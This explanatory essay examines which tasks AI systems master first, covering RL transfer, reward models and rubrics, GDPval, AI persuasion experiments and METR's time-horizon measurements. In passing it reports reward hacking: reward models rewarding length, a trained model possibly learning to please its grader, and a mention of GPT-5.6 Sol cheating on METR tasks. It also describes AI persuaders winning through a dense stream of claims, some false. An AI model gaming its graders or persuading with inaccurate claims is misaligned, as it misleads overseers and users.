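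Walking is the best evidence that iteration speed affects which physical tasks robots master first. Animals walked on land for hundreds of millions of years before any primate had hands, so if a skill's evolutionary age determined its difficulty, robots should have learned to handle keys and towels before they learned to walk, but they learned to walk first. Rivière and Denain's point about forgiveness offers another explanation. A foot can land slightly out of place without causing a fall, while a key has to enter the lock. Tasks that tolerate errors are also easier to simulate well, because the simulator's own errors matter less. We therefore can't tell from the success of walking robots whether fast practice or tolerance for error contributed more.

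Drone flight also fits the iteration-speed argument, but it hardly tests the evolutionary one. People never evolved to fly, so a drone that matches a human pilot doesn't contradict the evolutionary argument. Birds and insects have flown for a very long time, so a drone that could chase an insect through a hedge as well as a swallow does would be a counterexample.

Both arguments imply that robots will be slow to master folding clothes, so the difficulty of laundry isn't evidence for one over the other. Yet robots fold napkins commercially, even though this uses the same ancient skills of hand and eye as folding jeans, and cloth is hard to simulate in both cases. DYNA's robot folded one about every 1.7 minutes, and a bad fold did no harm. Quick, safe practice on real napkins could explain this success, but so could the fact that one napkin is much like the next. Jeans that vary in size, stiffness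 and starting position give a robot more to learn, even if each attempt takes no longer.

Physical contact is also hard for AI systems in a simulator. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 30 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The best AI agent succeeded in 52.7% of attempts when the main difficulty was remembering what had happened, 39.0% when it was precise and timely movement, and 12.0% when a task combined the two. The agent had particular trouble keeping its grippers in steady contact with objects, even though the simulator, unlike the real world, paused while the agent was reasoning.

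The gap between simulation and reality can't have caused those failures, because the agent never left the simulation. This is evidence against blaming everything on bad simulators. But the agent had not practised the tasks millions of times, so the result doesn't show how quickly it would improve with that much practice.

Physical Intelligence has proposed a third explanation, that Moravec's paradox reflects scarce data. On this view, people write down how to solve equations, but nobody writes down how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan, because everyone already knows how and no one can put it into words. Figure's comparison supports this explanation, since human video accounted for the whole difference between its two models. If slow practice on robots were the only obstacle, video of people could not have helped so much.

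The result counts less against the evolutionary argument, because Erdil accepts that machines can make up for worse algorithms with more data. That view is compatible with a model that needs tens of thousands of people to film their housework and still fails at nearly half its chores. Testing it would require comparing how much experience a robot and a child need to learn an evolutionarily old skill and a recent one, which success rates alone don't show.

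Business strategy would be the best test, because the two arguments lead to opposite predictions about it. Erdil lists parts of senior management among the work that AI should affect early, but a five-year plan takes five years to evaluate. The result also depends on interest rates, competitors and luck, and nobody can rerun the same five years with a different plan, so one company's results would be weak evidence of an AI system's skill at strategy. AI systems might still learn strategy from written histories of companies, without practice, although Erdil considered the shortage of data severe.

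## Tasks without an automatic score in RL-heavy training

A five-year business plan is hard to practise because its result comes years later. A model can write thousands of short stories or legal arguments in an hour, but they are hard to practise because no program can identify the good ones. Medical advice and research have both problems, since a patient may take years to get better or worse, and no answer key lists which hypotheses deserve a year of work.

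Reinforcement learning (RL) needs a score for every attempt, so tasks that can't be scored automatically could fall behind as developers put more of their effort into RL. Karpathy thinks this is already making AI progress "jagged". He expects models to improve rapidly at mathematics and programming, possibly beyond the best experts, but to lag at creative and strategic work and at tasks that need context and common sense. On this view, the gap widens with each round of training.

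The opposite expectation is that training on scored tasks also improves performance on unscored ones, and that developers will find usable scores for work that now depends on human judgement. Under either view, models could write better every year, but the two views differ on whether writing can improve as fast as mathematics.

### What carries over from mathematics and code

RL on mathematics changes the same parameters that a model uses to draft a contract. If the training strengthens general habits, such as checking a result or dropping an approach that isn't working, the model's contracts may improve too. But it may also strengthen habits that suit only mathematics, such as treating every question as if it had one short answer.

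*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) tested how far such gains spread. The researchers trained the programming model Kimi K2.7 Code by RL alone on 1,700 expert-built tasks, then tested it on six outside benchmarks. It improved on all six, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. On SWE-Marathon, whose software projects take hours and are longer than anything in the training, it went from completing 1 of 20 tasks to 5. The paper concludes that the model already had most of the subject knowledge and had learned "a way of finishing work". That should help with other long tasks, though 20 tasks is a small test, and finished work, such as a complete legal argument, can still be poor.

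*Breaking Barriers* (2025) found that training a model by RL on mathematics slightly reduced its accuracy in other subjects. The study tested the model on both every 100 steps. After the first 100 steps, accuracy had risen by 1.74 points in mathematics and fallen by 0.31 points in the other subjects, where it never rose above its starting level. The gap between mathematics and the other subjects kept growing until about the end of the first full pass through the training data, at 600 steps, and then levelled off.

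A third experiment found that mathematics was the best subject to train on. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained separate specialists in mathematics, code, general reasoning and SQL (a language for querying databases), then tested each on the other three subjects. It reports bounds, the levels of accuracy that the theory guarantees with high probability, which are more cautious than ordinary test scores. The bound was higher than the untrained model's in nine of the twelve combinations. Training on mathematics raised the bound for all three other subjects, including by 25.9 points for general reasoning. Training on SQL lowered the bound for mathematics by 4 points.

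The two results for mathematics are hard to compare because they use different tests and measures. The starting model may also matter, because a model with little previous training can lose many marks by rambling or never stating its answer clearly. Almost any RL will correct that, and the improvement then looks like transfer between subjects. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which training on mathematics and logic puzzles together improved both, but adding code generation often made the model worse.

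All of these experiments test whether training on one checkable subject helps with another. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) comes closer to the question about essays and advice. It varies the training prompts separately from the type of score, which came either from a verifier that checks for a right answer or from a reward model that predicts how much people would like a response.

Performance in mathematics and code hardly depended on the training prompts or on whether the reward came from a reward model or a verifier. Training on chat prompts with a reward model worked almost as well as training on mathematics with a verifier. Open-ended responses kept improving only with a reward model, and they improved more when the training prompts were more open-ended. With a verifier, the gains levelled off regardless of the prompts.

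So skill at mathematics may transfer to essays only up to a point, and a developer who wants better essays has to find some way of scoring them. The experiment used small models and no human subjects. Other models judged the open-ended responses, so "better" means better in those models' judgement.

### Whether RL adds abilities

Transfer would be a weak route to new skills if RL only made models more reliable at things they could already do. Researchers usually study this with pass@*k*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others:

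pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@256 of about 92%. It looks incompetent on a single try and nearly perfect on 256. Training can therefore improve one measure while making the other worse, as in this invented example with two problems:

| | Pass rate before RL | Pass rate after RL | pass@256 before RL | pass@256 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 30% | 90% | about 100% | about 100% |
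| Problem B | 1% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| Average | 15.5% | 45% | 96% | 50% |

After RL the model is much better on a single try, but it has stopped using the rare approach that solved problem B.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues found that models trained by RL did better than the models they started from when each had one try at a problem, but worse when each had many. They concluded that RL had made the models sample good reasoning more often without teaching them any new reasoning. Later that year, Nvidia researchers argued in *ProRL* that such experiments had stopped training too early. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, and it solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt.

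A high pass@*k* can also come from luck. If the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model that guesses at random has a 23% chance of guessing correctly at least once in 256 tries. The starting model may therefore have only guessed the answers to some of the problems it "could already solve".

The 2026 evidence leans towards Yue's side but doesn't settle the matter. In the controlled experiments described earlier, RL barely changed the chance of at least one success in 16 tries, except in the smallest model. The Kimi researchers also thought their model had mostly known the material beforehand, though they inferred this from the pattern of improvement. But *From Pixels to Digital Agents* mentions work in which periodically refreshing the model during RL raised the limit of what it could generalise to.

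The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a task has two steps and the model gets each right 1% of the time. It gets both right once in 10,000 tries, so pass@256 is about 2.5%. If RL on other problems raises each step to 90%, the model will complete the whole task 81% of the time. RL has only made two existing skills more reliable, but the model now usually completes a task it almost never completed before.

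For tasks without an automatic score, the success rate on a single try matters far more than pass@256. A proof checker can pick out the one attempt in 256 that works, but a client who receives 256 legal arguments, one of them excellent, still needs a lawyer to read them all. Even if RL only makes models more reliable, that is the improvement unscored tasks need most, provided that the gain carries over to them.

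### Scores learned from human preferences

The oldest way of scoring open-ended work is to ask people. Nobody can afford to have people read millions of training attempts, so developers collect a limited number of comparisons and train a reward model to predict them. People see two responses to the same request and choose the better one. The reward model assigns each response a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores to fit the choices, usually with this formula:

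P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Once the reward model predicts choices well enough, it can score every attempt in RL using little compute.

A reward model learns whatever predicts people's choices, which may not be what they value. Suppose people like thorough answers, and thorough answers tend to be long. The reward model can then predict many of their choices from length alone. This does little harm while it only ranks ordinary answers, but RL will push the system being trained towards answers that are long without being thorough. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI note in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) that reward models tend to overfit to length, formatting quirks and the biases of the people who made the comparisons.

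Developers know about this problem and try to correct for it when they report results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives "length-adjusted" scores for HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, presumably because longer answers tend to score higher. Astra scored 63.4%, up from 60.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gain was larger on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, from 83.0% to 97.6%, but only 1.4 points on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. Progress was therefore slow on some automatically scored tasks too, which makes it less clear that the gap between tasks with and without an automatic score is widening.

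### Rubrics and model judges

Another method uses a language model as the judge. In its simplest form, the judge reads a response and rates it from 1 to 10. A rubric gives the judge more to go on, by listing what a good response to that particular question should contain. In the method of Gunjal and colleagues, each criterion has a weight, the judge decides whether the response meets it, and the reward is:

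reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

One of the medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with severely acidic blood. The textbook formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidity all at once is dangerous, so the reference answer recommends about 150. The rubric has two essential criteria, each with a weight of 1: applying the formula correctly and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. Three important criteria, at 0.7 each, cover showing the calculation, using the patient's data and explaining why the first dose is only partial. An optional criterion, at 0.3, covers interpreting a test result. The last criterion, at 0.9, covers avoiding the common mistake of leaving out the risk of overcorrection. The weights add up to 5.3.

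In an invented example, one answer works through the calculation in detail, interprets the test result and then recommends all 780 units without a warning. If the judge gives it credit for the calculation, it earns 2.7 of the 5.3 points, or 51%. A second answer recommends 150 units and explains the danger of giving more, but shows no calculation. It earns 2.6 points, or 49%, so RL with this reward would slightly favour the dangerous answer.

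A judge can avoid this by reading the rubric and giving one overall rating instead of adding up fixed weights. Gunjal and colleagues tried both methods and found that the overall rating worked better. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts, with 16 attempts at each. Compared with training on a judge's rating without a rubric, the best method raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test. Both figures are relative, so a rise from 20% to 26.2% would count as 31%.

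A smaller experiment, which used HealthBench conversations for training and a separate 1,000 for testing, gives more detail about where the improvement came from.

| How the model was trained | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, judge sees only the response | 23.9% |
| RL, judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL, rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
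| RL, rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| RL, rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer did no better than the reference answer alone. Much of the improvement therefore depended on somebody already having a good answer. Getting one is feasible for common medical questions, but much less so for writing a novel or solving an open research problem.

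The HealthBench scores are also open to doubt because GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards in training and graded the final test. The trained model may have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The multiple-choice test, which has an answer key, is better evidence, and it showed a smaller gain.

Rubrics can fail because they leave out something important. A rubric for a short story might require a consistent narrator, a vivid setting and an ending that resolves the conflict, and a dull story can have all of them. Mistakes are especially hard to list in advance. In the medical experiments, removing the criteria about common mistakes did not change the score, perhaps because the model that wrote them had not predicted which mistakes the trained model would make.

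Rubrics can also improve training where an automatic check already exists, because they can penalise nonsensical reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that one group got better results by combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions than by using either alone. Better scoring for open-ended work may therefore improve mathematics too, in which case it would help tasks without an automatic score but not necessarily close their gap with tasks that have one.

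### Splitting work into checkable parts

A rubric still relies on a judge for every criterion, but a program can check some parts of a task. In a legal brief, it can check that every cited case exists, that the quotations match the judgments and that the document is within the page limit. The judge then mainly has to assess whether the argument is sound and likely to convince a court.

OpenAI found a simple case of this in GDPval, its benchmark of professional work. GPT-5 often lost to human experts because of bad formatting. More than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares. Prompting GPT-5 to convert each file into an image and inspect it eliminated the squares and cut the share of slide presentations with glaring errors from 86% to 64% (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). Together with the other changes to the prompt, this raised GPT-5's win rate against the experts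 by 5 percentage points.

That is an easy way to improve work that has no automatic score. But the improvement is limited because the easiest parts to check are often not the ones that determine the work's quality.

### Research without a metric

AI research is a useful test of that limit, because much of the work is programming. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the findings. The people who graded the results had spent months on the same questions. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for.

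Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage and a separate budget for computing. It could search the web, run experiments and send drafts to AI reviewers. The agents did all the engineering, with human help for only one software fault. They read the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

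The original authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. One planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both wrote papers about what didn't work and left more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers also ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, an error a program could have caught.

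AI reviewers had noticed many of the faults. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, and its criticisms overlapped with those of the human experts. But it listed serious faults among trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents also gave too much weight to the verdict of one outside AI reviewer that was more favorable than the rest.

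Kirgis and colleagues suggest that progress here could be rapid if a model can recognise bad research more reliably than it can do good research, because RL could then use its verdicts as scores. They add that their evidence can't establish this, because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate but been useless for training.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the markers knew that an AI system had written them. Narayanan, one of the study's authors, had also argued that AI reasoning was far from replacing researchers. However, another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same failings. The result supports the prediction that agents will master the engineering in a research project well before they master choosing what to try and when to start again, but it doesn't show how long the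 delay will be.

### Professional work under blind comparison

GDPval covers a much wider range of work. Experts in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and editors, wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had produced in their jobs. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. The main results cover 220 of the tasks. For each one, other experts in the same occupation ranked the model's work and a human expert's work without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour.

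In September 2025, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human expert's in 47.6% of cases. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. If OpenAI graded both sets of results the same way, models improved very quickly at work with no automatic score while developers were relying heavily on RL, which is strong evidence against the idea that models don't improve at such tasks.

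The percentages count ties as successes, so when there are any ties, a model that matched the experts would score above 50%. If 20% of comparisons were ties and the two sides split the rest evenly, the model would score 60%. GDPval also gives the model full instructions and all the necessary files at the start, and requires one finished product. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) notes that a real lawyer may have to talk to the client before deciding that a brief is needed, and then revise it after the client's comments.

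Progress since then has been less even. OpenAI did not include GDPval in its launch results for GPT-6 Astra. On a version of the benchmark adapted by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it nearly completed FrontierMath's hardest tier. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons, and a 45-point deficit means Astra would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol. Astra may have stopped too early on the GDPval tasks, since it took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45. It did better than Sol on Artificial Analysis's tests of business workflows and of reasoning about professional documents, so a general decline in office work is unlikely.

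GDPval also shows how hard it is to turn expert judgement into a training score. Human experts agreed with each other on only 71% of comparisons. OpenAI trained a model to imitate them, and it agreed with them 66% of the time. OpenAI considers this automated grader less reliable than experts and doesn't use it as a replacement. Having experts score training attempts would be slow. If each comparison takes an hour, marking 16 attempts at one problem against a reference takes two working days, while a program can test 16 pieces of code in seconds.

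Even so, training can improve results on these tasks. OpenAI reports that it trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether its GDPval performance would improve, and it did. The company doesn't give the size of the gain or describe the scoring, so outsiders can't tell whether the model got better at the work or just at pleasing graders.

### Persuasion as a measurable outcome

Researchers can measure whether an argument changed somebody's mind, even though its quality is a matter of judgement. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did this, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group discussed something unrelated.

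The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the system that had outperformed them didn't significantly improve their results.

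The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With the AI restricted to human speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Listeners were hardly more likely to feel lied to when more of the claims were false.

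In a fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. But when the researchers recontacted people from the political experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on new donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

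The researchers prompted existing models to provide information and did no training of their own, so the models' skill at persuasion must have come from earlier training, whether on text, human preferences or other tasks. This supports the case for transfer. A forecaster who put persuasion in the slow group because no program can score an argument would have been wrong.

But the result is also a reason to be wary of human judges. In the political conversations, the feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A reward model trained on such people's ratings would probably learn to reward a dense stream of confident claims, whether or not they were true. Developers could also use changes of opinion directly as RL scores, since they take only about 15 minutes to collect. This would train a system to be more persuasive, but its score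 would not depend on whether its claims were accurate.

### Whether the user can check the work

A score used in training is separate from a user's later check of the result. Developers may have an excellent way to score a task whose results the user can't judge, and they may lack any way to score a task whose results any user can judge.

| | User can tell good work from bad | User can't tell |
|---|---|---|
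| **Developer can score it automatically** | A spreadsheet formula with known results | A formal proof, for someone who isn't a mathematician |
| **Developer can't score it automatically** | A speech for a friend's wedding | Legal advice, for someone without a lawyer |

A wedding speech is hard to train for, but the user can ask for ten drafts and keep the best. A system that writes a good speech one time in five is already useful. The user can't choose between ten drafts of legal advice, so the system has to be right nearly every time before the user can safely rely on it.

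For an expert, the threshold is much lower. Suppose a task takes an expert *H* hours, checking the model's version takes *R* hours, and the model's version is good enough with probability *w*. If the expert tries the model once and does the task personally when the result is bad, the expected time is:

*R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

This is faster than doing the task without the model whenever *w* is greater than *R* ÷ *H*. A GDPval task takes seven hours, so if checking takes one hour, the model only has to succeed more than one time in seven.

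The calculation assumes that the expert notices bad work. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, and the expert approves all the good work but misses half of the bad. Then 11% of the approved work is bad. If the expert can't tell good work from bad, that rises to 20%, and the hour of checking achieves nothing. Fluent, confident writing makes bad work harder to notice, because people often take those qualities as signs of competence.

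Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* describes an economic model by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu in which checking AI's work becomes the main limit on its value. They observe that firms have so far used AI mostly where the results are quick to check. Using a second AI system to check the first can give users false confidence, because two systems with the same assumptions can make the same mistake. People learn to check work by doing it, often in junior jobs, and Catalini worries that AI is taking over that work.

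## Task length, context and reliability

One forecasting rule is that the longer a task takes skilled people, the later AI systems will master it. Forecasters can apply this rule even when they can't tell how an AI system would practise the task. For example, no program can mark a legal brief, but most litigators could estimate how many hours one takes to write. METR has turned the rule into a formula that gives a chance of success for a task of any length.

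Long tasks take longer to practise, and they offer more chances to make a mistake. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices its errors, will finish 61% of tasks with 50 steps but only 13% of tasks with 200. Real agents notice some of their errors. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) attributes much of the progress on long tasks to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

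### METR's formula

Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on software and research tasks that took from one second to about 30 hours. They ran AI agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each agent, relating its success rate to the time people needed:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. If the task is exactly as long as the horizon, the right side is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Halving the task's length adds β to the left side. METR's average value for β is about 0.6, so halving the length multiplies the odds by about 1.8.

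Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon. A 30-minute task is two halvings below that, so the log-odds of success are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, a chance of about 77%. For an eight-hour task, the log-odds are −1.2 and the chance is about 23%.

METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can work for two hours.

The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that the curve would have a different shape if long tasks failed only because small risks of error add up. The chance of success would then halve with every additional two hours, from 84% for the half-hour task to 6% for the eight-hour one. METR's curve has more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones than this, which is what one would expect if tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, as they did for GPT-5. The 77% is therefore an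 average over many half-hour tasks, not the chance of success on any particular one.

### Horizons at higher success rates

A 50% success rate is too low for most work that nobody checks. At an 80% success rate the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so the task has to be 1.39 ÷ 0.6 = 2.3 halvings shorter than the 50% horizon, or about a fifth as long. The table extends the calculation to other success rates for an agent with a two-hour horizon. The last column assumes that horizons double every four months.

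| Success rate required | Longest task at that rate | Wait until two-hour tasks reach that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours | None |
| 80% | 24 minutes | 9 months |
| 95% | 4 minutes | 20 months |
| 99% | 36 seconds | 31 months |

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons about five times shorter than 50% ones. The gap is wider for some later models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. The 50% horizon is nearly 11 times longer, which corresponds to a β of about 0.4. METR's suite then had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so the 50% figure was very uncertain and the true gap may have been smaller.

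The last row of the table is an extrapolation that nobody has tested. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. If one scoring program in 50 wrongly rejects everything, even a perfect agent scores only 98%. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to those at lower reliability, since the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar so far.

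People don't reach 99% on these tasks either. Epoch AI notes that METR's human testers succeeded on only about half of the one-hour tasks, although some lacked the right expertise or gave up early because of how METR paid them. A forecaster needs to know what success rate the job requires, and the rate competent people achieve at it is a better starting point than perfection.

### Current horizons

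*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the growth of METR's 50% horizon. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, could do tasks that took a programmer about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached about 3 hours in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours.

The estimated growth rate of the horizon depends on where the trend line starts. In January 2026 METR calculated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It corrected an error in its horizon estimates that March. Going from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings, or about two years at the slowest of these rates and 11 months at the fastest.

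The 12-hour figure is itself a loose estimate, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. To measure an agent's limit, METR needs tasks that the agent fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest it had. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. Errors in those estimates could shift the longest horizons even without the dispute over how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

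METR has since added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its new evaluations in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information's claim that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. This is second-hand, but the commentator Naam cites a similar task length, 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated that figure from Anthropic's own capability index.

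### Horizons outside software

Nearly all of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons for other kinds of work from nine existing benchmarks. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR assumed β was 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score given the tasks' lengths.

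| Kind of task | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's system) | Not comparable, as METR used another method | About 20 months |

METR estimated that AI systems were about two years behind in computer use compared with software and reasoning. Poor mouse control may be one reason, since the OSWorld paper attributed 75% of failures on its benchmark of desktop tasks to inaccurate clicks. But agents also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's structure as text.

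Computer use has improved a great deal since then. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that people took a median of about 112 seconds to do OSWorld's tasks and that the best systems completed a little over 40% of them. A year later, on OSWorld 2.0, the median task took people 1.6 hours and the best agent completed 20.6%. If every task had the median length and β were 0.6, that score would imply a horizon of about 20 minutes, roughly ten times METR's figure for early 2025. A doubling every four or five months would produce that much growth. This estimate is rough, because the two versions contain different tasks and stronger models have come out since June 2026. It suggests that the gap between computer use and software has hardly closed, because the best horizon for software was already around 12 hours.

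METR found no field in which growth was clearly slowing. But benchmarks tend to cover tasks that are easy to score, and the same bias weakens the evidence for Wei's law. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks for fields where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, were mostly missing from the comparison.

### Where length predicts little

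A horizon is useful only if longer tasks are harder for the agent. METR checks this with β. If β is below 0.25, doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by less than 1.28, and METR considers the relationship too weak for a horizon to mean much.

The length of a video only weakly predicts whether a model will answer questions about it correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR calculated that the model's success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. Irrelevant footage might explain why length matters so little, so METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions for which annotators had marked the relevant parts of each video. The length of those parts made little or no difference to its success rate.

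METR's explanation is that a question about a long video doesn't require more steps than a question about a short one. Someone with an interactive player can also skip to the right scene and answer a question about an hour-long video in a few minutes. Video length is therefore a bad estimate of the time a person needs, so the result doesn't count against the rule about human working time.

Price was no better a predictor on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with prices attached, where o1's success had no significant correlation with a job's price range. This surprised METR, because the work resembles other software tasks for which human time predicts success well. Part of the reason may be that a client's budget and urgency also affect the price.

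Even the time a person needs for a task can be a misleading guide to how hard it is for AI. Epoch AI cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that chess programs of the early 1990s would have had time horizons of hours or days, when computers could do hardly any other work of that length. Language models can likewise search texts that would take a person days to read. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, longer questions were clearly harder for GPT-4 Turbo, but only weakly so for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Length seems to stop predicting failure once a system has nearly mastered a kind of task.

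### Context

METR times people who are skilled but new to the project. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that isn't in the task description or known to most outside experts. For example, a programmer who maintains software may guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs, and know whether the company would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

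How long a task takes depends heavily on context. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make some repairs to METR's own software as its maintainers did. METR found that AI agents' results on these repairs matched the agents' time horizons if it measured the repairs' length by the contractors' times, but not if it used the maintainers' times.

A manager who asks staff how long a job takes will therefore get a misleading input for the formula. If an employee needs 30 minutes for a repair, an agent with a two-hour horizon would appear to have a 77% chance of success. But if a newcomer would need 5 to 18 times as long, the right length to use is 2.5 to 9 hours, which lowers the chance to between 45% and 21%.

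Some tasks need information that an agent can't work out however long it takes. Epoch AI gives the example of replying to emails that one of its researchers had received. A reply takes a few minutes to write, and language models write fluent ones. But an AI system doesn't know whether he is interested in a job, when he is free to discuss it, or what he and the sender said about a project when they last met. Giving the system access to his calendar would be easy, but recording his conversations would raise privacy and security problems, and other people would have to accept it.

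An AI system that can do each short task in a long project might still fail at the project. In principle any project can be divided into one-minute actions, and AI systems can do a great many one-minute tasks. But each action depends on the ones before it, so whoever does it has to know what has already happened and why.

Context may matter less as horizons grow. The later version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses one month as a milestone partly because new employees finish onboarding and start to be useful at around that point. A system with a one-month horizon might be able to learn about a workplace as they do. This assumes that it is allowed to ask colleagues questions and read their files, and METR's tests don't measure whether it would ask the right questions.

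### Messy tasks

Besides context, ordinary work has features that METR's tests mostly leave out. The goal may be unclear or change halfway through. The agent may need other people's agreement, or some people may be working against it. An agent can rerun a failed test, but it can't undo some steps, such as emailing a customer or deleting a record that has no copy. When a task includes such steps, the agent has to get them right the first time, so its average performance over repeated attempts is less relevant.

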